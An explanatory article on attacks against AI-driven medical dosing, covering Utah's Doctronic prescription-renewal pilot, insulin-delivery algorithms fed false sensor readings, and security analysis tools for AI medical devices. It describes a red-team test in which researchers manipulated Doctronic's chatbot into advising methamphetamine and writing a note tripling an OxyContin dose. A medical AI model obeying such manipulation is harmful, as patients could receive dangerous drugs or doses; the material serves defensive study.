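According to *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks*, the attacks worked on both flagship and lightweight models, and the bad advice often continued into later turns of the conversation. A refined version of the attack worked on the client side, in the software on the user's own device, so the patient could be the victim rather than the attacker, as with AudioHijack.

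The study was a simulation, and the models it tested are now at least a year old. It measured only the advice the models gave. A company could pair any of these models with software that refuses to dispense thalidomide, but the study didn't test how much that would help.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In Utah, a language model system from the company Doctronic began handling prescription renewals in mid-December 2025 (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026, calling it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, so Utah used a regulatory sandbox, which lets officials waive rules for a limited time.

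The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Although the document is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. The original list of permitted drugs had 192 entries, including vitamin E and blood thinners.

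A patient proves their identity through an outside service and sends a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Image recognition software reads the name, drug and dose. The system then checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Next, the chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If everything fits the medical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, and otherwise a doctor decides.

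The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The pilot was still in its first phase after about seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97 percent of the time. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review.

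These figures come from ordinary patients. The agreement's benchmarks cover approvals, agreement with doctors, technical failures, requests for a human and patient satisfaction, but none measures resistance to manipulation. The cybersecurity clause focuses on data leaks and software integrity. It requires the company to keep up with new threats but does not mention adversarial testing of the chatbot.

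### What researchers got the chatbot to write

The security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot in January 2026. Mindgard's researchers obtained dangerous outputs by exploiting the hidden instructions that govern the chatbot's behaviour and giving it false regulatory news. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* lists vaccine conspiracy theories, a recommendation of methamphetamine for social withdrawal, advice on making that drug, and a clinical note that tripled a patient's dose of the opioid painkiller OxyContin.

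The clinical note is probably the most important of these. Most of the manipulation affected only the researchers' own session, but SC Media reports that the note could carry the altered dose to a human clinician for approval. A doctor would probably question a tripled opioid dose, but would find it harder to notice a symptom missing from an otherwise normal note.

Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that Mindgard contacted Doctronic on 23 January and received an automated message on 25 January that the issue was resolved. Mindgard replied on 27 January that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish. Doctronic's support system closed the ticket again on 29 January.

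Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, told Axios that the company does its own adversarial testing and excludes controlled substances from all its programmes, whatever appears in a conversation or note. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), he said that the Utah system is structured differently from the public chatbot and identifies the medicine from the patient's records. He added that a researcher might get the chatbot to promise a prescription, but that the chatbot cannot change the code that issues one. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

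Utah's AI office told MedCity News that it knew about such risks before the pilot began and valued independent testing. On its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office reports no serious safety incidents and mentions "hard stops" against dispensing controlled substances. It also concludes that the safeguards make harm to "typical users" much less likely, which may well be true, but Mindgard was not testing what happens to those users.

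### What the Utah system could have issued

Under the pilot's rules, none of the outputs Mindgard obtained could have become a prescription. OxyContin and methamphetamine are controlled substances, neither is on the drug list, and the system is not allowed to raise a dose. Pavelle is right to distinguish what a chatbot writes from what the prescribing software does, and some people alarmed by the test ignored that distinction.

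It is less certain how well the software enforces the distinction. The agreement forbids renewals of unlisted drugs but does not require software separate from the language model to block them. The Utah version appears to have no published adversarial test.

If the rules hold, the worst an attack could do is probably to get a listed medicine renewed at the usual dose when the patient should no longer take it. This can still be serious. In Perrone (2026), *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding.

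A patient who wants such a renewal can get it by lying, as they could with a human doctor. Interference by someone else is more worrying. In a client-side attack like the one in the Korean study, malicious software might change the patient's answer about bleeding before the model receives it. An attacker could also make the chatbot refuse a renewal, leaving the patient to wait for a doctor or go without the medicine. Nobody seems to have tried either attack on Doctronic.

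### Why the last check matters most

A model's refusal depends on the wording of the conversation, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings. But software that checks a drug's name against a fixed list gives the same answer however persuasive the conversation was. Thalidomide is not on Utah's list, so a model tricked into recommending it still couldn't renew a prescription for it, provided the check happens outside the model.

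The same reasoning applies to the dose limits on the invented infusion pump and could be used to judge each safeguard in the Utah system. The middle column of the table is inferred from the design, not from tests.

| Safeguard | Could a manipulated conversation defeat it? | What is planned for it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's own judgement | Yes | The company can tune it to approve more renewals |
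| Match with dispensing records | Not if separate software makes the comparison | It stays for renewals |
| Drug list | Not if separate software enforces it | The company hopes to add drugs |
| Doctor's review | Sometimes, because the doctor relies on what the chatbot gathered | It moves to after the renewal, then shrinks to a sample |
| Pharmacist | Sometimes, because a harmful renewal can look routine | It stays |

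Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer any renewal to a doctor. Drug Topics (2026) describes them as central to the new workflow. They can catch an unusual dose or an interaction with another medicine the patient collects from the same pharmacy. But the agreement does not provide for them to see the patient's conversation with the AI system, so they would have little reason to object to a normal dose of a familiar medicine.

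A drug list is also limited because it cannot account for changes in the patient. Lisinopril, a common blood pressure medicine, is on the list, but it can harm a fetus. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a dispensing record won't reliably reveal a recent pregnancy. The system's only source for that information may therefore be the conversation, which is the part an attacker can most easily reach.

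The office considered requiring access to patients' full medical records but only recommended it, arguing mainly that the list already leaves out the drugs for which such records matter most. This argument is not very convincing, because the original list includes metformin, several statins and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and the same memo mentions kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins and thyroid tests as useful information that a full record may contain.

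The memo proposes stronger checks for some medicines. It recommends removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists one drug as removed. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the chatbot would have to ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting medicines, and refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was worrying. The patient would also need a doctor's visit after about 90 days and recent laboratory results on file. Someone who controls the conversation could falsify the answers, but the visit and the laboratory results would be much harder to fake.

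### Where Utah is removing checks

In a letter of 20 April 2026 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called on the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason in April, but doctors will stop reviewing every renewal once the first phase ends.

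The state has reasons for wanting to reduce review. Failure to take medicine as prescribed accounts for an estimated 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, according to the memo, and slow renewals contribute to the problem. Doctors who approve refills from a queue often look at little information themselves. Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without asking a prescriber, though according to the memo the comparison with pharmacists is imperfect because they can talk to patients face to face.

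Under the agreement, doctors review every decision for 1,000 patients in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10 percent sample. Either way, the patient may have taken the medicine before anyone sees a mistake. With a random sample of 5 to 10 percent, as in the third phase, there is only a 40 to 65 percent chance that a doctor would review at least one of ten harmful renewals.

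The 250 patients in the first phase are also too few to rule out uncommon errors. Even if none of them received a dangerous renewal, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That result would not limit how high the rate could be under attack, because it may be that none of the patients attacked the system.

Some of the planned changes would weaken other safeguards. Doctors judged 31 percent of the system's referrals overly cautious, and Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. Fewer referrals would help ordinary patients, but a referral is one of the few things that could stop a suspicious renewal. The company also hopes to add injectable medicines to the list once it has shown the system is safe.

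Letting an AI write first prescriptions would remove more protection than lengthening the list of medicines it can renew, because a first prescription has no earlier one to compare it with. In a short commentary, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, Yesil (2026) reports that other companies in the sandbox are moving into chronic disease refills and initial acne prescriptions. The state has also asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. In a letter of 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for continued physician oversight.

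### Refills through a smart speaker

*Mitigating Cybersecurity and Privacy Risks in Telehealth Smart Home Integration* (Pulivarti, Littlefield and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, covers programmes that provide hospital care in the patient's home. Patients use their own smart speakers to answer daily check-in questions, book appointments or request prescription refills. The speaker sends a recording to the voice assistant's supplier, whose software interprets it. An application then passes the request to the hospital's systems, partly through another contractor.

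NIST's news release *Securing Smart Speakers for Home Health Care* warns that an attacker could alter a prescription. The guidance it accompanies lists five sample threats. In one, someone alters voice commands on their way to a contractor, so that the hospital's systems take the wrong action.

Pulivarti and colleagues recommend six kinds of control:

- **Access control:** give each user and system only the access it needs, and require more than one proof of identity.
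- **Authentication:** verify every user and device before it reaches hospital data.
- **Continuous monitoring:** watch network traffic for unusual patterns.
- **Data security:** encrypt stored data and data in transit.
- **Governance:** keep track of systems, settings and software interfaces.
- **Network segmentation:** separate the hospital's devices from the patient's own, for example with a dedicated router.

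These sensible measures protect networks, accounts and data, but none of them checks the sound itself. If an attacker uses a laser or ultrasound to request a refill, the speaker will encrypt the forged command and deliver it intact, so the network traffic will look normal. Speech recognition takes place on the voice platform, and Pulivarti and colleagues leave that platform's security to its supplier. They advise hospitals to find out how their suppliers manage risk.

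The guidance comes closest to addressing the problem when it recommends that only the patient should be able to reach their medical data through the voice application, but it does not explain how the application should recognise the patient. A voice check would be weak protection because synthetic voices have worked well against phones. A second proof of identity would help much more if the patient had to give it on another device for every refill, not just when setting up the speaker.

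A forged refill request may do little harm if a clinician and a pharmacist handle it as usual. Forged answers to the daily check-in could do more harm, because the hospital might use them to decide whether a patient needs attention. If an attacker answered "no" to a question about breathlessness, a nurse might not call. No drug list or pharmacist would catch that error, though the hospital's home monitors might. In automated insulin delivery, the device can act on a false reading before any clinician sees it.

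## False glucose readings in automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so they must take it as a drug. In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) warn that too much insulin can kill a person within hours and too little within days. Automated insulin delivery systems use readings from a glucose sensor to adjust the dose every few minutes, mostly without anyone's approval. They are the clearest example of software that gives a drug based on an input, although the input is a sensor reading rather than a sound.

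### Sensor, algorithm and pump

The sensor sits under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, typically every one to five minutes. An algorithm on the pump or a phone calculates how much insulin to give from the latest readings and a record of recent doses. The pump delivers the insulin under the skin, and later readings show the effect. Even without food, the patient needs a small, steady supply of background insulin, which the algorithm can raise, lower or stop.

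*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes two delays that make automated insulin delivery difficult. Glucose under the skin lags behind glucose in the blood, and fast-acting insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to reach its peak. Many systems therefore forecast glucose levels and dose for the forecast, but insulin delivered because of a wrong forecast can't be removed.

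Current systems rely on users to announce meals and exercise, according to Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*. Manufacturers want to remove this step. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a trial in 24 adults of an algorithm that may keep glucose on target without meal announcements. Dropping the announcements would make life easier for patients, but it would also remove one of the few inputs that don't come from the sensor.

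### How a false reading becomes a dose

The simplest way to calculate a correction dose is

dose = (reading − target) ÷ correction factor,

where the correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose. Suppose that the true value is 6 mmol/l, which is also the target, and that one unit lowers glucose by 2 mmol/l. The right correction is zero. If an attacker makes the sensor report 14, the algorithm calculates (14 − 6) ÷ 2 = 4 units. In the units common in the United States, the two readings are 108 and 252 mg/dl.

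Four units would lower glucose by 8 mmol/l, but this patient's glucose is only 6. The formula isn't accurate at such low levels, because the body releases some stored glucose, but anything below 3.9 counts as low. A severe low can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death.

If the algorithm applied only this formula every five minutes and the reading stayed at 14, it would order 4 units each time, for a total of 48 within an hour. Real systems prevent this by counting insulin on board, the insulin that the pump has delivered but the body has not yet used. OpenAPS, an open-source system that patients set up themselves, subtracts the expected effect of this insulin before it calculates a dose. After the first 4 units, it would predict a fall in glucose from 14 to 6 and order no more insulin.

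Other safeguards limit how fast insulin can build up and how much can be active at once. The original OpenAPS algorithm changes only the background rate, and never sets it above three times the day's highest scheduled rate or four times the current one. For a patient who normally gets 1 unit per hour all day, the limit is 3 units per hour, so a false reading can add at most 2 units per hour. The table applies these safeguards to the example, ignoring the insulin that wears off.

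| Safeguards in use | Unneeded insulin in the first 30 minutes | In the first two hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 units | 96 units |
| Count of active insulin | 4 units | 4 units |
| Count and speed limit | 1 unit | 4 units |
| Count, speed limit and a 2-unit limit on active insulin | 1 unit | 2 units |

Even 2 unneeded units could bring this patient down to about 2 mmol/l, so the safeguards mostly give the patient more time to respond. OpenAPS's designers chose the speed limit so that patients could always recover by eating fast-acting carbohydrate. But patients have to know that they need to eat, and during an attack the screen shows 14 mmol/l and a low-glucose alarm that relies on the same sensor doesn't go off. Patients may notice trembling or confusion and check with a finger-prick meter, but they may not if they are asleep.

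The count of active insulin also has a weakness. If glucose stays high when it should be falling, more advanced versions of OpenAPS predict a higher value and can keep giving extra insulin. An attacker could trigger this response by holding the reading at 14 mmol/L.

The protection from the limit on active insulin depends on its setting. OpenAPS sets it to zero by default, which stops a false high reading from adding insulin but also prevents the system from treating a genuine high. AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features*, a guide to a related phone app, suggests starting with the average meal dose plus three times the highest background rate. For someone who takes 5 units with a meal and 1 unit per hour in the background, the limit would be 8 units, twice the false dose. The app also has fixed ceilings, such as 12 units for an adult and 3 for a child. The lower ceiling doesn't necessarily make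 a child safer, because one unit lowers a small child's glucose much further than an adult's.

Features that speed up the response to meals also speed up the response to a false reading. AndroidAPS can give small extra doses, each no larger than the smallest of three amounts: the background insulin for a set period such as 30 minutes, half the insulin currently required, and the amount left before active insulin reaches its limit. In the example, the background amount is the smallest, at 0.5 units. A dose of this size every five minutes would deliver 3 of the 4 unneeded units in half an hour, compared with 1 unit through the background rate.

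*ReLUSyn* (2021) models an attacker who makes a neural-network controller repeatedly choose doses just under the maximum. A cap on single doses does not stop this attack, so the system also needs a limit on the total insulin delivered over time.

### An attack on a real sensor

In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested false readings with a real commercial sensor and a virtual patient. A simulator calculated the patient's glucose once a minute. Two pumps mixed a glucose solution with a salt solution to match that value and pushed the liquid through a small chamber containing the sensor. A phone passed the readings to OpenAPS, which calculated a dose, and the simulator used that dose to calculate the next glucose value. The sensor took about 2.4 minutes to respond to a change in the programmed value, which the team considered acceptable because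 real sensors and insulin also involve delays.

The team ran the same scenario three times, in which one virtual adult ate a meal containing 60 grams of carbohydrate. Without an attack, the readings differed from the true values by 3.6 percent on average. The team then attacked the system with a phone app they wrote, which replaced the readings stored on the sensor with higher ones for a set period. The average error rose to 18.8 percent, and OpenAPS recommended more insulin, with a spike about 100 minutes into the run.

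Sensors usually deactivate themselves when readings look abnormal or change too quickly, but this one stayed active. Correct readings came through when the attack occasionally lapsed, so the sensor was measuring properly all along. Its software didn't detect that the readings were being replaced. Bird and colleagues reported the problem to the manufacturer.

With an average error of 18.8 percent, the sensor under attack would still have met the 20 percent criterion that the team cites for acceptable performance. But an average can hide a short period of very large errors. For example, a reading of 14 for a true value of 6 is an error of 133 percent. If a sensor were that far off for 12 percent of a run and 3.6 percent off for the rest, its average error would still be about 19 percent.

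The experiment used a single virtual adult, with no patient or insulin pump. The sensor was in a laboratory chamber, so the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could reach one on somebody's arm. Bird and colleagues write that an undetected attack of this kind could become life-threatening, which is plausible, but they infer it from the recommended doses.

OpenAPS uses simple formulas much like the one above, not a neural network, and it responded correctly to the readings it received. The result is therefore evidence about false data injection, not adversarial examples, and a more robust algorithm might not have helped. Encrypting the connection between the sensor and the algorithm probably wouldn't have been enough either, because the readings were already false when they left the sensor. The sensor would have to reject changes from an unauthorised phone.

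### Falsely low readings without an attacker

A manufacturing fault has already produced false readings on a large scale. In November, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. The company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths potentially associated with the fault; 57 of the events and none of the deaths were in the United States. Abbott traced the problem to one production line, which had made about 3 million of the US sensors. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* gives a later count of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths by 7 January 2026.

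Bird and colleagues cite this recall, but it involved falsely low readings, while their attack raises readings. A falsely low reading can lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin, which raises their glucose. An automated system would probably hold insulin back. OpenAPS, for example, stops it completely while the reading is below a threshold and not recovering. Dose caps do not protect against this because they only prevent too much insulin. Bird and colleagues say an attacker could adapt their method to lower readings too.

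The reports suggest that people can act on false readings long enough to come to serious harm. The recall is not evidence that attacks are likely, since a production fault can affect millions of sensors at once, while the demonstrated attack needs a phone interacting with the particular sensor. Abbott advises patients to use a finger-prick meter when the readings don't match their symptoms. This would also help against an attacker, who would have to falsify the meter's reading too.

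### Where machine learning enters dosing

Venugopalan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no automated insulin delivery system used a deep neural network, because a network's decisions are hard to explain and a bad decision could be fatal. Since then, researchers have tried such networks on small numbers of patients. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials of AI in insulin treatment. In two of them, a neural network imitated an existing dosing algorithm.

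In one study, researchers trained a neural network to imitate an insulin-dosing algorithm, using about 4.5 million simulated days of the algorithm's decisions. Adults with type 1 diabetes then spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with each version. Their glucose was in the target range 86 percent of the time with the network and 87 percent with the original. Given the same inputs, the two versions' insulin doses differed by an average of only 0.031 units per hour, and the network needed about a sixth of the computing time.

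This is good evidence that the network works in ordinary use, but little evidence of how it behaves under attack. The average difference on typical readings doesn't limit the difference on readings an attacker has searched for, just as a speech recogniser's tolerance of white noise doesn't predict its response to noise computed to fool it. In the other trial, a six-person pilot, 99 percent of the network's small doses were within about 0.03 units of the original's. An attacker would look for inputs like those that produced the remaining 1 percent.

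Neural networks can also replace meal announcements. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a network that detected meals from glucose readings and then delivered a meal dose. It detected 83 percent of meals, after an average of 26 minutes, and about one in six detections was false. The trial involved no attacker, but false readings that imitated the rise after a meal could presumably trigger a meal dose.

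Attacks on research models have targeted predictions of future glucose. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) tested an attack on a neural network similar to the one in an FDA-approved dosing system. The altered readings only had to be physiologically possible, not close to the true ones, so after a meal they could be anywhere from 180 to 499 mg/dl. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) considers a design in which an anomaly detector screens the readings and the patient approves each dose. The patient may be looking at the same false reading, which makes approval a weaker safeguard.

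### Safety rules that use the same reading

In reinforcement learning, a controller goes beyond imitation by trying different doses and receiving a reward for keeping glucose close to an ideal value. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained a separate controller for each of 30 virtual patients over thousands of simulated days per patient. Without meal announcements, the controllers kept glucose in the target range a median of 87 percent of the time and caused no severe lows.

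Because trial and error can produce unsafe doses, Zhao and colleagues added separate rules that adjust each one. The rules reduce insulin at night and stop it when the reading is below 80 mg/dl. Otherwise they multiply the dose by

(latest reading ÷ 112.5) × (latest reading ÷ previous reading)².

With a steady true reading of 108, the multiplier is 0.96. If a false reading raises the value from 108 to 252, the multiplier rises to about 12, then drops to 2.2 for as long as the reading stays at 252. The rule that stops insulin below 80 wouldn't apply, however low the patient's real glucose was. These rules can correct a bad choice by the controller, but they amplify the effect of a false reading. The simulation modelled sensor errors as random noise, so it could not have revealed this.

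GlucOS, a system built by Venugopalan and colleagues, limits how much insulin a neural network can deliver. A simple, formula-based controller also calculates a dose, and the software lets the network deliver at most three hours' worth of background insulin more than the controller would. The team tested this limit on 21 virtual patients with a malicious model that gave ten times the correct dose. Without the limit, the patients' glucose was low the entire time. With it, they spent 78 percent of the time in the target range, compared with 88 percent under a benign model. The limit reduced the benign model's time in range by less than 2 percentage points.

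This is strong protection against a bad model, but Venugopalan and colleagues explicitly exclude tampered sensors. The simple controller would also use the false reading of 14, so the limit would rise with the dose. GlucOS also stops insulin when glucose falls much faster than its formulas predict, for example during exercise, but an attacker who controls the readings can hide such a fall.

An attacker may not need to tamper with the sensor. Venugopalan and colleagues suggest that someone could serve the patient a meal with a calculated amount of carbohydrate, so that accurate readings would mislead the neural network, but they did not test this.

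### What carries over to voice control

A safeguard works best when it relies on information that the attacker can't change, like the dose limits on the invented infusion pump. A count of recent doses would be useful on that pump too, because it could catch a series of forged commands that each stay within the rate limit but together deliver too much medicine.

Plausibility checks are harder to apply to spoken commands than to glucose readings. Glucose changes gradually and responds to food and insulin in roughly predictable ways, so software has some chance of detecting an impossible reading. A nurse may have a good reason to double an infusion rate at any moment, so software has much less to check a spoken command against. However, people nearby can hear the pump repeat a command, whereas nobody looks at all 288 readings that a sensor sends each day at five-minute intervals.

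The success of Bird and colleagues' attack is also poor evidence about attacks through a loudspeaker, because their app replaced the glucose readings directly.

In another trial that Rodrigues and colleagues review, adults with type 2 diabetes told an assistant based on Amazon's Alexa their morning glucose, and it replied with an insulin dose calculated from clinician-approved rules. Over eight weeks, 81 percent of them got their glucose under control, compared with 25 percent of those under standard care, and nobody had severe hypoglycemia. A misheard or forged number would enter the dose calculation just as a false sensor reading would. The patients could question a strange dose because they injected the insulin themselves, but they would lose that chance if the assistant controlled a pump.

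## Hazard analysis, testing and proof for AI medical devices

Before selling an insulin pump or a voice-controlled infusion pump, manufacturers have to argue that its remaining risks are acceptable. They usually base that argument on ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. They identify hazards, estimate the risk from each, reduce the risks that are too high and judge whether the benefits outweigh the rest. Once the device is on sale, they collect reports of problems and revise their estimates.

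### Why attackers have no failure rate

Under ISO 14971, risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. An annex splits the probability into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then causes harm. Suppose that worn rollers make the invented infusion pump run too fast once in 100,000 infusions, and that one in 20 of these episodes injures the patient. The probability of injury is then

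1/100,000 × 1/20 = 1/2,000,000 per infusion.

The manufacturer can estimate the first factor by running pumps until they wear out, and the second from clinical experience.

A forged voice command has no such failure rate. Its probability depends on whether somebody wants to harm a patient, and could jump when somebody publishes a working recording. The attacker also influences the second factor, for example by choosing a sedated patient who is alone at night. Censinet, a risk-management vendor, quotes the FDA's February 2026 guidance as ruling out the use of historical data or modelling to estimate the likelihood of a cyber incident.

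According to RegDesk, a consultancy that summarises FDA guidance, a manufacturer without data on the probability of harm can plan for the worst case or set the probability to 1. But if the manufacturer gives every attack a probability of 1, a laser attack from a distant bell tower ranks as high as an equally harmful flaw that anyone on the hospital's Wi-Fi could exploit.

### Exploitability and secure development

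Exploitability, or how easily an attacker could use a weakness, helps separate such cases. FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) still recommended evaluating an exploit's likelihood, its effect on safety and the severity of harm. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) lists exploitability among the factors that determine how much security a device needs. It also treats the exploitation of known vulnerabilities as a reasonably foreseeable failure, so a manufacturer can't leave attacks out of the safety argument just because they are deliberate.

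Censinet suggests scoring exploitability with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 3.1 multiplies four numbers that reflect the attacker's route, the difficulty of the attack, the access rights it needs and whether it needs a user's help. An easy ultrasonic attack that needs no rights and no help scores 0.9 out of a maximum of 3.9 if the analyst classes the route as "physical", and 2.8 if the route is classed as "adjacent". Neither class fits a loudspeaker two metres away, because CVSS defines "physical" as touching the device and "adjacent" as sharing a local network, but the choice between them triples the score.

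SW96, the *Standard for medical device security* (2023) from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), connects security with safety by setting requirements for managing security risks within the ISO 14971 process. TechNation traces it to two earlier AAMI reports, one mainly about design and the other about devices already in production. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2023) reported that the FDA recognised SW96 in November 2023. Analysing security and safety together matters because a security measure can create a hazard. For example, speaker verification might block a forged command, but it might also block a genuine "pause" from a nurse with a cold.

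IEC 81001-5-1, which RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device* cites in its 2021 edition, covers security activities throughout a product's life cycle. Manufacturers that follow it model threats, write code securely, test their defences by trying to break in, and supply updates, but they still have to identify sound as a possible means of attack. AAMI's CR515 deals specifically with machine learning, and 24x7 reports that the FDA recognised it in February 2026.

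IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment, adds a requirement for essential performance, meaning functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. It also requires equipment to stay safe when any single part fails. For the invented pump, essential performance would include delivering the set rate accurately. A forged command breaks no part, and the pump still delivers the set rate accurately, so tests of these two requirements would not reveal the problem.

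### The steps of STPA-Sec

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a hazard analysis that treats a device as a set of control loops and looks for commands that would be unsafe in a particular situation. STPA-Sec is the security version, from Young and Leveson's work on combining the two disciplines. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, list five steps:

1. Identify the unacceptable losses.
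2. Identify the hazards that could lead to them.
3. Identify the control actions in the system.
4. Work out when each control action would be unsafe.
5. Set constraints that keep an unsafe action from leading to a loss.

The analyst does not have to estimate how likely an attack is. But the method does not rank scenarios, so a manufacturer with a long list of them still needs to assess their severity and exploitability to decide what to fix first.

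### SAMD and five FDA-cleared devices

A company that makes dosing software may know diabetes well but know little about the flaws in every phone, glucose meter and router that a patient might connect to it. Hallajiyan and colleagues built SAMD, a software tool that helps find these flaws. It extracts the names of technologies, such as Bluetooth or an operating system, from a device's documents, then looks up each one in the CVE database, a public register of security flaws, and takes up to ten of the newest entries. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify which of these flaws could let someone feed false data to the device and to write an attack scenario for each.

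The team applied the tool to the documents of five FDA-cleared devices. The table's last column gives the share of scenarios that two other language models judged correct.

| Device | Purpose | Technologies found | Flaws selected | Flaws confirmed by hand | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 10 | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Measures bone density from CT scans | 2 | 8 | 6 | 100% |
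| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease in retinal images | 11 | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| KIDScore D3 | Rates embryos for fertility treatment | 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 5 | 17 | 8 | 100% |

SAMD found all 30 technologies that the documents mention, with a precision of 100 percent. This is its easiest task, because the tool deletes any name that doesn't appear word for word in the text. Manufacturers keep many details confidential, so the analysis of KIDScore is based on only two technologies.

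SAMD selected 57 of 165 database entries, and the researchers confirmed 36 of those (63.2 percent). It did worst on d-Nav, the only one of the five devices that works without a clinician's direct involvement. False alarms take some of an analyst's time, but a missed flaw may stay in the product. The team checked 22 of the 108 rejected entries for misses and found none. Because the sample was small, as many as 12 of the 108 could still be relevant flaws at 95 percent confidence.

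The search can also miss old flaws because it covers only the ten newest entries, and hospitals often run old software. A companion paper, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025), found that a camera for IDx-DR came with a computer running Windows 7. SAMD also discards flaws that only interrupt the data. This is reasonable in a study of false data, but for a voice-controlled infusion pump it would exclude an attack that suppresses the word "pause".

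### How far to trust a language model's grading

The tool is best known for the 95.3 percent accuracy of its attack scenarios. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each step was consistent with the device's description and the database entry, and relevant to injecting false data. A scenario counted as correct only if both models accepted every step.

That rule is strict, but the 95.3 percent averages five device scores, so KIDScore's single scenario counts as much as IDx-DR's 17 combined. Weighting every scenario equally gives about 89 percent, since the judges accepted 32 of 36.

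Both figures measure whether the scenarios are coherent, not how many of the attacks would work, because nobody attacked a device. The judges may also make the same mistakes as GPT-4o, and the researchers did not check the judges' verdicts against those of human experts on the full set.

People graded only five scenarios, one per device, to choose among three language models, and one of the five looks wrong. The paper pairs IDx-DR's Linux operating system with CVE-2019-0708 (BlueKeep), a flaw that affects Windows. This may be only a slip in a table, but it shows that a scenario can be detailed and fluent while describing an attack that couldn't happen.

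The results support using SAMD for a first draft. Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that an analyst would need 5.5 hours to do by hand what the tool did for IDx-DR in about three minutes. An analyst who has to discard several bad scenarios still saves most of a working day. The researchers recommend a final human review.

### The wider pattern

Mitra and colleagues report a manual analysis of 15 AI medical devices in which analysts concluded that 11 were vulnerable to false data injection. The possible consequences ranged from loss of vision to death. The analysts inferred this from known weaknesses in the models and in connected equipment such as cameras and phones, without attacking the devices.

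Mitra and colleagues also read the public summaries that manufacturers submit to the FDA. For more than 65 percent of AI devices, the summary described no security assessment or an inadequate one. Some companies may have assessed security without describing it publicly, so the share of devices that lacked an adequate assessment is probably lower. No summary mentioned a security assessment until 2014, but recent summaries mention security more often.

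The FDA's database held more than 1,460 reports of adverse events with AI devices from 2015 to 2024. About 61 percent of the reported problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negatives. The reports suggest that bad input is already an everyday problem, though they aren't evidence of attacks. A constraint that limits the effects of bad input would therefore be useful even if nobody ever attacked these devices.

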